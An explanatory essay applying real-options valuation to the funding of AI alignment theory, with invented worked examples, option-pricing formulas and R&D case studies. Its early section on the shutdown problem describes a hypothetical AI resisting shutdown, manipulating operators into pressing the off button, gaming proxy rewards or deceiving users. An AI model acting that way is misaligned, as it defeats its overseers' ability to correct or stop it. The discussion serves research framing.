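# Real-options valuation of alignment theory under uncertain AI timelines

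## What is a real option, and how is alignment theory like one?

Real-options valuation is a method in economics and corporate finance for pricing choices that a person or firm can make later. For example, a company that buys a mining lease pays now for the chance to dig if ore prices rise, and the method assigns that chance a value even if the company never digs. Similarly, money spent on alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue intended goals, buys the chance to develop a solution later if one is needed, with no obligation to use the result. No published valuation appears to treat alignment theory fully in this way, although economists have long valued other kinds of research as options, and some recent papers apply option models to decisions about AI.

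### What alignment theorists work on

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes the alignment problem as the technical challenge of keeping an advanced AI system's objectives compatible with human welfare as its capabilities grow. This is difficult partly because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which is only a proxy for what they want. A capable enough system may score well in ways its developers never intended. Alignment theorists look for definitions and proofs that would hold for a broad class of systems, including ones nobody has built yet.

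A long-standing example is the shutdown problem. Suppose that an AI system always picks the action with the highest expected score on its goal, and that its operators have a button that turns it off. For almost any goal, the system achieves less when it is off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it gets too large a bonus for being off, it has a reason to press the button itself or provoke the operators into pressing it. Theorists try to write down a decision rule under which the system does useful work, leaves the button alone and ensures that any successor it creates does too. They then try to prove that one rule can have all these properties. Proposals that secure one property tend to lose another.

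Other theorists study how much damage a bad proxy can do. One technique, quantilization, starts with a trusted source of behaviour, such as a human expert, whose actions cause an expected harm of *c*. The actions the expert might take are ranked by their proxy score, and the system chooses at random, in the expert's own proportions, from the top fraction *q*. No action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the expert, so the expected harm cannot exceed *c*/*q*. With *q* = 0.1, the system gets the high scores of the top tenth while causing at most ten times the expert's expected harm. The proof holds for any kind of harm and any system design, but it does not show how to build the trusted source. More abstract work studies what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove. Standard probability theory does not cover this case, because it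 assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Experimental alignment research studies existing models. A researcher might train or prompt a model in a certain way and measure how often it deceives its users. Such results arrive quickly and bear on products already in use, but they may not carry over to the next model. The quantilization bound will carry over, but before a company could use it, someone would have to turn it into a training method, test the method and pay to run it. Like an option, theory therefore has practical value only if someone later decides to spend more.

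### From call options to real options

A financial call option is a contract. The buyer pays a sum today, the premium, and in return may buy an asset such as a share at a fixed price, the exercise price, for an agreed period. If the share rises above that price, the holder can exercise the option and gain the difference. If it does not, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only the premium. With *V* for the value of the asset and *K* for the exercise price, the payoff before the premium is

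max(*V* − *K*, 0).

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, extended this idea from securities to firms. He split a firm's market value into the assets it already has and the present value of its opportunities to invest in future. He argued that each opportunity is a call option on a real asset, with the required investment as its exercise price. Myers distinguishes the two by whether an asset's final value depends on further spending that the firm is free to refuse. The published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), calls these opportunities "real options", the name still used. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a real-world action later at a cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms get such rights from patents and land, but also from technological knowledge they have built up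 over time.

Pindyck uses a small example to show why the right has a value of its own. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, which it cannot recover. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected revenue from building today is worth $1,100, for an expected profit of $300. Under the usual rule of investing when the benefits exceed the cost, the firm should build now. If it instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gives up the first sale but avoids owning a factory when the price is low. Its expected profit in today's money is then $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

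The same result follows from counting the option as part of the cost. Building today uses up the option, which is worth $386, so the true cost is $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory brings in. Waiting is not always better, though. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm would do better to build at once, because the sale lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a price fall.

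### The parts of the option

Pindyck's firm already owns its option and only has to decide when to use it. Alignment theory has an earlier stage, when the option does not yet exist and somebody has to pay to create it. The parts correspond as follows.

| Part | Call option on a share | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Price of the contract | Spending on theoretical research |
| Underlying value | Market price of the share | Worth of a working solution, which depends on whether cheaper methods fail |
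| Exercise | Buying the share | Turning a theoretical result into a working method and applying it to real AI systems |
| Exercise cost | Price fixed in the contract | Cost of that development and application |
| Expiry | Date fixed in the contract | The deadline, i.e. the last date at which a solution can still be applied in time to matter |
| Holder | Buyer of the contract | Whoever can decide to develop and apply the result |

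The premium on a share option buys a certain contract, whereas the premium on theory buys only a chance of a usable result, since the theorists may fail. The underlying value, which has no market price, is the harm that a working solution would prevent. It is zero if simpler methods would have prevented that harm anyway. The exercise cost includes engineers' time, computing power, and whatever a developer loses by going more slowly than its rivals. Tan uses the common term "alignment tax" for that loss.

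The holder is harder to identify. A foundation or a government may pay the premium, but theorists usually publish their work, and any AI developer can then exercise the option. That developer pays the cost of exercising it, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Myers found a similar problem in firms with risky debt. If a firm owes creditors a payment *P*, its shareholders gain from an investment *I* only when the asset is worth more than *I* + *P*, so the firm passes up some projects that are worth more than they cost. A developer who collects only part of the benefit of a safety method has the same reason to leave it unused. The simplest version of the option model avoids this problem by assuming that one funder pays for everything and counts every benefit.

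In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a paper on how firms adopt AI, Tewari (2026) takes three requirements for calling something an option from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal: a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision later. Alignment theory seems to meet the decision requirement whenever development is expensive enough to be worth refusing. The downside is limited to the premium as long as the research itself does no harm. The case is weakest on the credible right, because whoever funds a theorem cannot make a developer use it.

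### Three values with similar names

"Option value" can refer to several quantities, and a funder who mixes them up may draw the opposite of the right conclusion.

The most important quantity for alignment theory is the value of the option that research creates, meaning what the later chance to exercise it is worth. If that value exceeds the premium, a funder has a reason to spend. Tewari describes a similar choice for a firm that is unsure whether to deploy an AI system. The firm can wait, which costs nothing and leaves it free to deploy next year but builds no in-house skill. Or it can pay a limited sum for a pilot project, which builds skill and leaves the same decision open. In Tewari's model, the pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the skill exceeds the cost of the pilot. Funding alignment theory is like paying for the pilot, because the money creates something that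 waiting would not.

The value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by postponing an irreversible commitment until more is known. Here the commitment is the premium. One reason not to spend it yet is that a funder who waits a year may learn that simpler methods work well and the theory was never needed, and would still have the money for something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for safety work at a frontier AI company, has a similar policy of separating risks that call for research now from those that can wait until there is enough evidence to work with. The plan rests on the expectation that, if safety research speeds up in parallel, people will foresee the deferred risks early enough to develop mitigations.

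Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open while learning more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a two-period version. In an example with invented numbers, clearing a forest today brings 10 now. Whether the forest is cleared today or later, clearing it also brings a later gain of 40 or loss of 30, with equal chances, so 5 on average. A planner who works only with averages would clear the forest later anyway, and so values leaving it alone today at 5. A planner who expects to learn the outcome before deciding will clear it later only in the good case, and values leaving it alone today at 0.5 × 40 = 20. The quasi-option value is the difference,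 15. Clearing the forest today is worth 10 + 5 = 15, so the first planner clears it and the second waits.

Clearing the forest immediately can be the right choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If clearing brought 20 now instead of 10, immediate clearing would be worth 25 and would be the right choice, although the quasi-option value would still be 15. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that a positive quasi-option value settles the decision.

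Economists disagree about how quasi-option value relates to the real-option value of waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two are formally equivalent. The OECD, in *Quasi-option value*, treats them as related but distinct and cites a later proof by Traeger. The forest example slightly favours the OECD's position, because the ability to wait raises the value of the best available plan from 15 to 20, a gain of 5, whereas the quasi-option value is 15. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

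In AI, the nearest equivalent to clearing the forest is releasing a powerful system that nobody can recall. Quasi-option value would then favour delaying the release, which is a different policy from paying theorists. More relevant to theory is Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between information that arrives whether or not anyone acts and information that arrives only through the action. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to learn whether there is oil. Their argument for postponement holds in general only for the first kind of information. If information comes only from acting, the case for taking some action is stronger. A funder of alignment theory faces both kinds of uncertainty, because experience with ordinary AI products will reveal whether cheaper methods fail, with or without the theorists, but the funder can learn whether a line of theory is fruitful only if somebody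 pursues it.

People also use the term more loosely. The online essay *When is AI safety research harmful* includes the argument that "option value" favours continuing safety research of uncertain worth, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, since people who earn their living from a programme make it hard to end. Nobody in that exchange estimated the option's value or the cost of keeping it.

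### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and the units are arbitrary. There is no deadline yet. The theory either succeeds or fails, and the result is ready when the funder needs it.

A funder pays a premium of 1 for a line of alignment theory. The research succeeds with probability 0.1. Independently, cheaper methods fail with probability 0.3, and the theory is needed only if they fail. A solution is worth 100 if it is needed and nothing otherwise. Exercising the option costs 20.

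Suppose first that the funder has to commit. If the theory succeeds, development must begin before anyone knows whether cheaper methods will fail. The solution is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average and costs 20, so the gross value is

0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1.0.

After the premium, nothing is left, and the funder might as well keep the money. Now suppose that the funder can learn whether the theory is needed and decide afterwards. Development goes ahead only when it will bring in 100, and the gross value is

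0.1 × 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 2.4,

or 1.4 after the premium. Flexibility is worth 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. (That this equals the net value is an accident of the numbers, because the committed funder exactly breaks even.) The possible outcomes show where the difference arises.

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff if committed | Payoff if flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory fails | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory succeeds, needed | 0.03 | 80 | 80 |
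| Theory succeeds, not needed | 0.07 | −20 | 0 |
| Expected value before the premium | | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The two funders do equally well in the case that matters most. The flexible funder gains only by not spending 20 on a method that nobody needs, which is worth 0.07 × 20 = 1.4. It still loses the premium 97 times out of 100, so a record of mostly unused results would not be evidence that the spending was a mistake.

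Flexibility has this value because a solution's worth varies so much. If a solution were always worth exactly 30, the average would be the same as before, but there would be nothing to learn, and both funders would get 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1.0. For firms adopting AI, Tewari proves more generally that a wider spread around the same average never lowers the value of waiting or of running a pilot, and does not change the value of deploying immediately.

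The value of flexibility depends just as much on the exercise cost. If that cost were 40, a funder who had to commit would be spending more than the expected return of 30, so they would not develop the theory and would lose the premium. The flexible funder would still have an option worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8, or 0.8 after the premium. If the exercise cost were zero, both funders would have 3.0 before the premium, so flexibility would be worth nothing.

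*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe from then on. Among the fixed rules tested, committing to a division before knowing how productive safety research will be loses little value, unless safety research also advances capability. In the example above, commitment destroys more than half of the option's value. Two differences help explain why the results diverge. Gan's regulator is uncertain how productive safety research will be, while the funder here is uncertain whether anyone will need the theory. Gan's stock of knowledge also takes effect as it grows, at no separate cost, whereas a successful theory in the example costs 20 to put to use, and in seven cases out of ten there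 is no reason to pay that.

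## How is slow research valued as an option when nothing sets a deadline?

In the worked example, the theory was ready whenever the funder needed it. Real research takes years, and the delay lowers its value even if no deadline ever arrives, because people value money later less than money now. The standard way to compare sums at different dates is net present value (NPV). An analyst lists a project's expected costs and earnings for each future year, divides each amount by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the payment, and adds up the results, counting costs as negative. At a discount rate of 4 percent, 100 received in ten years is worth about 68 today. The usual rule is to invest if the total is positive.

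### Research that can stop early

NPV works well for a project whose steps are fixed in advance, but in research each result affects what people do next. A calculation based on a single average path of costs and revenues includes money that the laboratory would refuse to spend on developing failures. Lint (2002), in *Retrospective Insights from Real Options in R&D*, calls this a naive use of NPV because it ignores that a firm will drop a product if the market looks bad when the research is finished.

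An NPV analysis that included every chance to stop or wait would give the same extra value as an option model, so the discounting itself is not at fault. McDonald and Siegel (1982) point out in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that investing today and investing tomorrow are mutually exclusive, so a firm should compare their NPVs and take the higher one.

Most research projects offer several such chances, because paying for one stage gives the right to pay for the next. This makes them compound options, which are options whose exercise buys another option. The worked example becomes a compound option if the funder splits the premium of 1 into a first stage costing 0.4 and a second costing 0.6. Suppose the first stage gives promising results with probability 0.25, and the second stage then succeeds with probability 0.4. If the first stage disappoints, the second cannot succeed. The overall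 chance of success is still 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. As before, all numbers are invented, and there is no discounting yet.

```
Stage 1: pay 0.4
├─ 0.75  disappointing: stop
└─ 0.25  promising
         Stage 2: pay 0.6
         ├─ 0.6  fails: stop
         └─ 0.4  succeeds
                 ├─ 0.7  not needed: do not develop
                 └─ 0.3  needed: pay 20, gain 100
```

The way to value the tree is to start at the end and work backwards. A finished theory is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24, because the funder develops it only if it is needed. Just before the second stage, a promising line of research is therefore worth 0.4 × 24 − 0.6 = 9. At the very start, the whole programme is worth

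0.25 × 9 − 0.4 = 1.85.

The same programme was worth 1.4 when the funder paid the full premium at once. Paying in stages adds 0.45 because the funder avoids the second-stage cost of 0.6 in the three cases out of four where the first stage disappoints. If the expensive stage came first, with the same probabilities, the saving would be only 0.3. A funder of slow research therefore gains by starting with cheap work that could expose a dead end, but adding stages that reveal nothing does not increase the programme's value.

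### When to exercise an option that never expires

Once a theory is finished, its holder has to decide when to pay for development. In the tree, the holder learns for certain whether the theory is needed. More often, the evidence arrives gradually and never settles the matter. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem for an option with no expiry date. In the notation that Dixit and Pindyck made standard in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), their model has these inputs:

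- *V* is what the project would be worth if the holder developed it today.
- *K* is the exercise cost, which is fixed and impossible to recover.
- α is the average yearly growth rate of *V*, also called its drift.
- σ is the volatility, i.e. the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in *V*.
- ρ is the yearly discount rate, which must be higher than α, or it would always pay to wait longer.

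The value *V* follows geometric Brownian motion, a random path on which percentage changes in one period are independent of those in the last. Suppose that the holder decides to invest the first time *V* reaches some threshold *H*. The gain at that moment will be *H* − *K*, but nobody knows when it will come. McDonald and Siegel show that the right to receive 1 at that uncertain moment is worth (*V*/*H*)ᵝ today, so the option is worth

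(*H* − *K*) × (*V*/*H*)ᵝ.

A higher threshold means a larger gain but a longer wait. The best compromise is

*H* = β/(β − 1) × *K*.

The number β is the solution greater than 1 of the equation ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0, which gives

β = ½ − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − ½)² + 2ρ/σ²).

β measures how steeply the present value of a future gain falls the further *V* is below the threshold. When *V* is half the threshold, a gain of 1 received when *V* reaches it is worth ¼ today if β is 2 and 1/16 if β is 4.

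With a discount rate of 4 percent, no drift and volatility of 20 percent, σ² is also 0.04. The equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2 and the threshold is 2*K*. The holder should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, rather than invest as soon as value exceeds cost, as under the NPV rule. These inputs are not extreme, since McDonald and Siegel put the yearly volatility of the stock market at about 20 percent. In the published version, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), they value the option for risk-averse investors with diversified holdings, and again find that waiting until benefits are twice the costs can be best for reasonable inputs.

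In the worked example, developing a finished theory immediately would bring in 30 on average and cost 20, for a gain of 10. Under the base-case inputs the threshold is 40, so the holder should wait until the chance that cheaper methods fail rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The option to wait is worth 20 × (30/40)² = 11.25, slightly more than the 10 from immediate development but much less than the 24 in the tree, where the holder learns immediately whether cheaper methods will fail. Zero drift is a natural assumption because someone who expected their own estimate to rise should already have raised it. Geometric Brownian motion is only an approximation because a probability cannot go above 1.

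The assumed drift has a large effect on how long the holder waits. If *V* fell by an average of 5 percent a year, β would be 4 and the holder would wait only until *V* was a third higher than cost. McDonald and Siegel use such a decline to represent rivals who gradually compete away a firm's profits. They also allow *V* to drop suddenly to zero, which matters for a theory that may come too late. Their formula does not cover an option that expires on a known date.

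### Why volatility raises the value

The worked example showed that flexibility is worth more when outcomes vary more. Higher volatility likewise raises the option's value here, because the holder gains from every large rise in the project's value but loses no more from a large fall than from a small one if both would lead the holder not to invest. The formulas above give the following values for a discount rate of 4 percent and no drift.

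| Volatility | β | Threshold, as a multiple of cost | Option value when *V* = *K*, as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 0.45 |

The last column is for a project whose value equals its cost, so investing today has an NPV of zero. At 20 percent volatility, the right to invest in it later is still worth a quarter of that cost.

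Volatility gives people more reason to buy the option, but it also raises the threshold for exercising it, so they wait longer to do so. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, found that uncertainty depresses investment more when investors can reconsider at each stage of a project. For alignment theory, great uncertainty about whether anyone will need a result could justify doing more research but developing the result later.

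Uncertainty doesn't always make an option more valuable. It adds nothing if it is resolved only after the money is spent, as with the committed funder in the worked example. Lint cites Huchzermeier and Loch's finding that high technical uncertainty can substantially reduce the value of flexibility in radical projects. McDonald and Siegel mention other exceptions. If a project's value moves closely with the stock market, risk-averse investors will demand a higher return when that value becomes more volatile, which can cancel the gain. More variance can also lower the option's value if a modest fall would permanently end the project.

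### Valuations of real research

Vaccine research shows how much the right to stop can matter. *A Model of R&D Valuation and the Design of Research Incentives* (Hsu and Schwartz, 2003) describes a firm that expects to spend $20 million a year for two and a half years finding a vaccine, then $25 million a year for four years on clinical trials. At the start, the firm expects the vaccine to work in 75 percent of people, and buyers will pay nothing for one that works in fewer than 70 percent. Before starting trials, the firm revises its estimates of the vaccine's quality and the cost of trials, and can stop.

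Hsu and Schwartz simulated 50,000 such projects. The firm abandoned 53 percent of them after the first phase and brought 45 percent to market, with an average effectiveness of 84 percent. The project was worth $2.16 million at the outset, even though trials would not be worth their cost if the estimate was still near 75 percent after the first phase. They conclude that the project is worth starting because the firm can drop weak candidates before paying for trials. In *Patents and R&D as Real Options*, Schwartz similarly found that the option to abandon makes up a very substantial part of a project's value when the project is marginal or the uncertainty is large.

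The same model can also compare ways of paying for research that has no profitable market. Hsu and Schwartz lowered demand to represent a vaccine for poor countries, which made the project unprofitable. They then tested several subsidies, each expected to cost a sponsor $80 million.

| Subsidy | Chance of a successful vaccine | Sponsor's cost per person successfully vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Grant at the start | 3.5% | $10.38 |
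| Sponsor pays 96.5% of research costs | 55% | $2.35 |
| Promise to buy at a fixed price | 35% | $0.61 |
| Promise to buy at a price that rises with quality | 43% | $0.57 |
| Rising price, plus 90% of research costs | 47% | $0.56 |

The grant does badly because the firm still has to pay for the trials, so it continues only with exceptional candidates. A grant of about $44 million is enough to get the firm to start. Raising it to $80 million does not change the chance of success, and the firm keeps the extra money. Longer patents do not help either, because the market is so small that the firm would refuse the project even with a 1,000-year patent.

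A grant to alignment theorists has the same weakness if AI developers have to pay the exercise cost themselves. The vaccine results suggest that a funder may get more from the same money by reserving some of it for development, or by promising to pay for a method that works. A purchase promise requires a test of quality, which clinical trials provide for vaccines. Designing such a test for an alignment method would itself be a research problem. Hsu and Schwartz leave out the possibility that firms misuse the money, which they think would mainly weaken the case for grants and cost sharing.

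Fusion power has a timescale closer to that of alignment theory. In *Real Options Valuation of Fusion Energy R&D Programme*, Bednyagin and Gnansounou treat public spending on fusion research as the premium on an option to build commercial power plants from about 2050. Their baseline strategy has 22 years of research, with a 90 percent chance of success, followed by one demonstration reactor. In the accelerated strategy, governments build two or more demonstration reactors of different designs at once.

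| | Baseline | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Length of demonstration stage | 20 years | 15 years |
| Chance that demonstration succeeds | 80% | 85% |
| Yearly cost of demonstration | €2.3 billion | €4.0 billion |
| Present value of revenues from plants | €324 billion | €417 billion |
| Present value of costs of plants | €203 billion | €261 billion |
| Reported value as a simple option | €245 billion | €303 billion |
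| Reported value as a compound option | €231 billion | €285 billion |

Bednyagin and Gnansounou compare the baseline option value of €245 billion with research costs of €36 billion and conclude that the programme is clearly worth its cost. They find that accelerating the programme adds €58 billion. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, where the extra money gains only one year and one percentage point, acceleration adds €11 billion, which is close to its cost.

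Their option values are probably much too high, because the calculation appears to discount the cost of the plants twice. The €203 billion is already a present value, since subtracting it and the €36 billion from revenues of €324 billion gives €85 billion, exactly the NPV they report for the programme. The option formula then discounts the €203 billion again, over 42 years at 2.25 percent, to about €79 billion. Without this second discounting, the formula gives about €129 billion. Revenues minus plant costs are €121 billion without any option, so flexibility adds only about €8 billion. Bednyagin and Gnansounou also add the €245 billion option value to the €85 billion NPV to get €330 billion, which counts the revenues twice.

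The case for acceleration is more robust. Even when value is calculated simply as revenues minus costs, acceleration raises the value of the plants from €121 billion to €156 billion, for about €15 billion of extra demonstration spending before discounting. The comparison does not isolate the value of speed, because the accelerated programme is also more likely to succeed.

In the reported fusion results, volatility has almost no effect. Revenues are so far above the twice-discounted costs that governments would almost certainly build the plants, so the right not to build them is worth little. Alignment theory in the worked example is the opposite case, because the option is not exercised in most of the possible outcomes.

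The Westinghouse Science and Technology Center, a corporate laboratory, also used the approach to choose between projects. It tried the approach on 13 early-stage research projects and later extended it to its entire portfolio. The process combined option pricing with decision analysis to make the necessary data easier to collect. *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis* describes this process and reports that the resulting funding choices can differ radically from those under the NPV rule. This is evidence that a laboratory can run such a process at a reasonable cost, but it does not establish that the selected projects did better.

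Vonortas and Desai (2007), in *‘Real options’ framework to assess public research investments*, propose treating a public research strategy as a chain of real options. They want agencies, which often set strategy and budget separately, to use a single process for both. They argue that the method can in principle cover long-term basic research. Of these applications, theirs is the closest to alignment theory, but it only proposes a method and does not estimate what basic research is worth.

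Better evidence would come from checking old valuations against what happened, as Lint did for three industrial projects. In the early 1990s, the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens considered a new way of making iron from coal. Both the full project and its pilot plant had a negative NPV, but building the pilot looked worthwhile under an option model based on volatile energy prices. Hoogovens then improved its existing plants so much that the new process lost most of its cost advantage, and engineers redirected the research to a different furnace design. Philips used an option model to justify research on optical tape, which could store about a hundred times as much as a compact disc. Engineers built a working prototype, but further development was expensive, and the DVD met the demand for storage first. Based on a third model, Philips also worked on analog and digital video standards in parallel,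 then dropped both when the existing VHS standard held its position.

Neither company exercised its options as planned, which does not by itself show a mistake. More seriously, the models left out much of what decided the outcome. The Hoogovens model tracked energy prices, while managers worried more about whether the process would work at full scale. Lint recommends combining option models with simple scoring methods that cover technical and organisational questions.

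### Why patience pays in basic science

Commercial research usually has some kind of deadline, even if the option model leaves it out. Optical tape was useful only until another technology did the same job. A drug patent limits the years in which a firm can earn high profits. Corzo Santamaria, Portela and Schwartz (2026), in *Valuation of Regulatory Risk on Pharmaceutical R&D*, estimate that losing two years of exclusive sales reduces a drug project's value about as much as a 30 percent cut in its cash flow.

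A result in basic science normally stays useful however late it arrives, so delay reduces its value only through ordinary discounting. People can still apply a theorem that took thirty years to prove whenever they need it. A slow programme also gives its funder more time to learn whether the result will be needed before paying for development.

The choice of discount rate can still be decisive over several decades. In Bednyagin and Gnansounou's middle scenario for fusion, the programme's NPV is €562 billion at a discount rate of 2 percent, €95 billion at 4 percent and €3 billion at 6 percent. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal to use rates that decline with time, from 4 percent for the first five years to 3 percent up to year 25, 2 percent up to year 75 and 1 percent after that.

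In the worked example, the option was worth 2.4 before subtracting the premium of 1. Suppose the funder pays the whole premium today, but the theory takes years to mature. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the 2.4 falls to about 1.6 if the theory takes ten years and about 1.1 if it takes twenty. The research is worth its premium if it takes less than about 22 years, or about 29 years with Weitzman's declining rates.

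## How much value does slow theory lose when a deadline is close?

Slow theory can be worth its premium when there is no deadline, but AI development may impose one. If developers deploy a dangerous system before the theory is ready, the theory may be useless. The option then has an expiry date that nobody knows in advance.

### A deadline works like a higher discount rate

The simplest model of an unknown deadline assumes a constant hazard rate λ. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Over a short interval of 1/*n* of a year, the chance that the deadline arrives is about λ/*n*, so the chance that it does not is 1 − λ/*n*. A theory with a maturation lag of τ years is ready in time only if the deadline stays away for *n*τ such intervals in a row, which has probability (1 − λ/*n*)^(*n*τ). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

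e^(−λτ).

The hazard rate λ is easier to picture as a median deadline *M*, the number of years within which the deadline has an even chance of arriving. Since e^(−λ*M*) = ½, λ = 0.693/*M*, and a theory with lag τ is in time with probability (½)^(τ/*M*). If the median is five years, a theory that takes five years is in time with probability ½, and one that takes ten years with probability ¼. The model assumes a constant hazard, so if five years pass without the deadline arriving, the median remaining time is still five years. It also treats λ as known, although λ is very uncertain in practice.

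Continuous discounting at a yearly rate ρ multiplies a payoff τ years away by e^(−ρτ). A deadline with hazard rate λ changes this factor to e^(−(ρ + λ)τ), so the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. *Patents and R&D as Real Options* treats drug research the same way. Schwartz assumes a constant chance per year that a project's value drops to zero, for example because a rival wins the patent or the drug has a terrible side effect, and adds that chance to the interest rate in the valuation equation.

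A median deadline of five years has the same effect as raising the discount rate by about 14 percentage points. In the worked example, at a discount rate of 4 percent, a median deadline of 20 years reduces the longest lag worth funding from about 22 years to about 12, and a median of five years reduces it to slightly less than five.

### The worked example with a deadline

In the worked example, the funder pays a premium of 1 for an option worth 2.4. Suppose now that the theory takes exactly ten years, and leave out ordinary discounting to isolate the effect of the deadline. The net value is

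2.4 × e^(−10λ) − 1.

| Median deadline | Hazard rate per year | Probability of being in time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | +1.40 |
| 20 years | 0.035 | 0.71 | +0.70 |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| 2.5 years | 0.277 | 0.06 | −0.85 |

These medians, like the other numbers, are invented and are not forecasts. The funder breaks even at a median of about 7.9 years.

For any other median, the longest lag worth paying for is 1.26 times the median, because 2.4 is 2 to the power of 1.26. Doubling the option's value to 4.8 times its premium would extend that lag by only one median. An option worth a thousand times its premium would break even at a lag of about ten medians, so someone who thinks a solution would prevent an enormous harm could justify very slow theory even with a close deadline. But the same belief also makes faster work more valuable, so the funder would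 still have to compare the two.

The table assumes that the funder pays the whole premium today. In the two-stage version of the example, the funder pays 0.4 at the start and 0.6 later only if the first stage is promising. If each stage takes five years and the median deadline is also five years, the programme is worth

0.25 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 24 − 0.6) − 0.4 = 0.125.

Paying in stages turns a loss of 0.40 into a small gain and lowers the break-even median from 7.9 years to about 4.2. Part of the gain comes from not paying for the second stage if the deadline has already passed. A funder who could not tell whether the deadline had passed would gain only 0.05.

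In another respect the table is too optimistic, because it treats development as instantaneous. If turning the theory into a working method took two years, those years would add to the lag, and with a five-year median the option's value would fall from 0.60 to 0.45.

A deadline also makes waiting for evidence less worthwhile once the theory is finished. Under McDonald and Siegel's rule, with the earlier inputs, the holder of a finished theory should wait until it is worth 40, twice its development cost. If the option may expire at any moment, λ is added to the discount rate in that rule too, and the threshold falls to about 33 for a 20-year median and 28 for a five-year median. The theory in the example is worth 30 on average, so with the closer deadline the holder should develop it immediately, without finding out whether anyone needs it. Even without a deadline, the option was worth only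 1.0 instead of 2.4 to a funder who commits to development without that information.

### When the lag is uncertain

Nobody knows exactly how long a theory will take. Suppose the median deadline is five years and the ten-year theory is equally likely to take five years or fifteen. The probability of finishing in time is 0.5 in the first case and 0.125 in the second, which averages 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a theory that takes exactly ten years. The average is higher because the probability halves with every five years of delay, so finishing five years early adds 0.25 while finishing five years late subtracts only 0.125.

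The same holds for any spread of lags around a given average. As the lag τ grows, e^(−λτ) falls more slowly, so its average over several possible lags is higher than its value at the average lag. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which applies to all convex curves.

How much this helps depends on the pattern of possible lags. In an exponential lag, the chance of finishing is the same every year, however long the work has already taken. If the average is *m* years, the researchers finish at a rate of 1/*m* per year while the deadline arrives at a rate of λ. The probability that they finish first is

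(1/*m*) / (1/*m* + λ) = 1/(1 + λ*m*).

A theory might instead need four steps in sequence, each with an exponential lag averaging *m*/4. The probability of being in time is then 1/(1 + λ*m*/4)⁴. The next table gives this probability for an average total lag of ten years, with the net value in brackets.

| Median deadline | Exactly ten years | Four random stages | One exponential lag |
|---|---|---|---|
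| 20 years | 0.71 (+0.70) | 0.72 (+0.72) | 0.74 (+0.78) |
| 5 years | 0.25 (−0.40) | 0.30 (−0.27) | 0.42 (+0.01) |
| 2.5 years | 0.06 (−0.85) | 0.12 (−0.71) | 0.27 (−0.36) |

When the deadline is distant, it hardly matters whether the lag is fixed or exponential. With a five-year median, an exponential lag brings the net value back to about zero. With a median of 2.5 years, the theory is four times as likely to arrive in time under an exponential lag as under a fixed one, but it is still not worth its premium.

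### The same result for investment in general

Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, prove a matching result for ordinary investment. A firm that does not mind risk can pay a fixed cost *K* to start a project. Revenue begins only after a random delay, the time-to-build, which is independent of demand. Demand *X* follows geometric Brownian motion with drift α, and the firm discounts at the rate ρ. When the firm invests, the project is worth

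*X*δ/(ρ − α) − *K*,

where δ is the average of e^(−(ρ − α)τ) over the possible delays. The firm should invest once *X* reaches

β/(β − 1) × (ρ − α)*K*/δ,

with β defined as in McDonald and Siegel's model.

Their Lemma 1 compares a delay with a mean-preserving spread of it, which adds random variation that averages zero whatever the original delay is. The more spread-out delay always gives a higher value before investment and a lower threshold, so the firm invests earlier. By Jensen's inequality, spreading out the delay raises δ because the discount factor is convex, and the delay enters the formulas only through δ. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, had already proved this, first for exponential delays and then for any mean-preserving spread.

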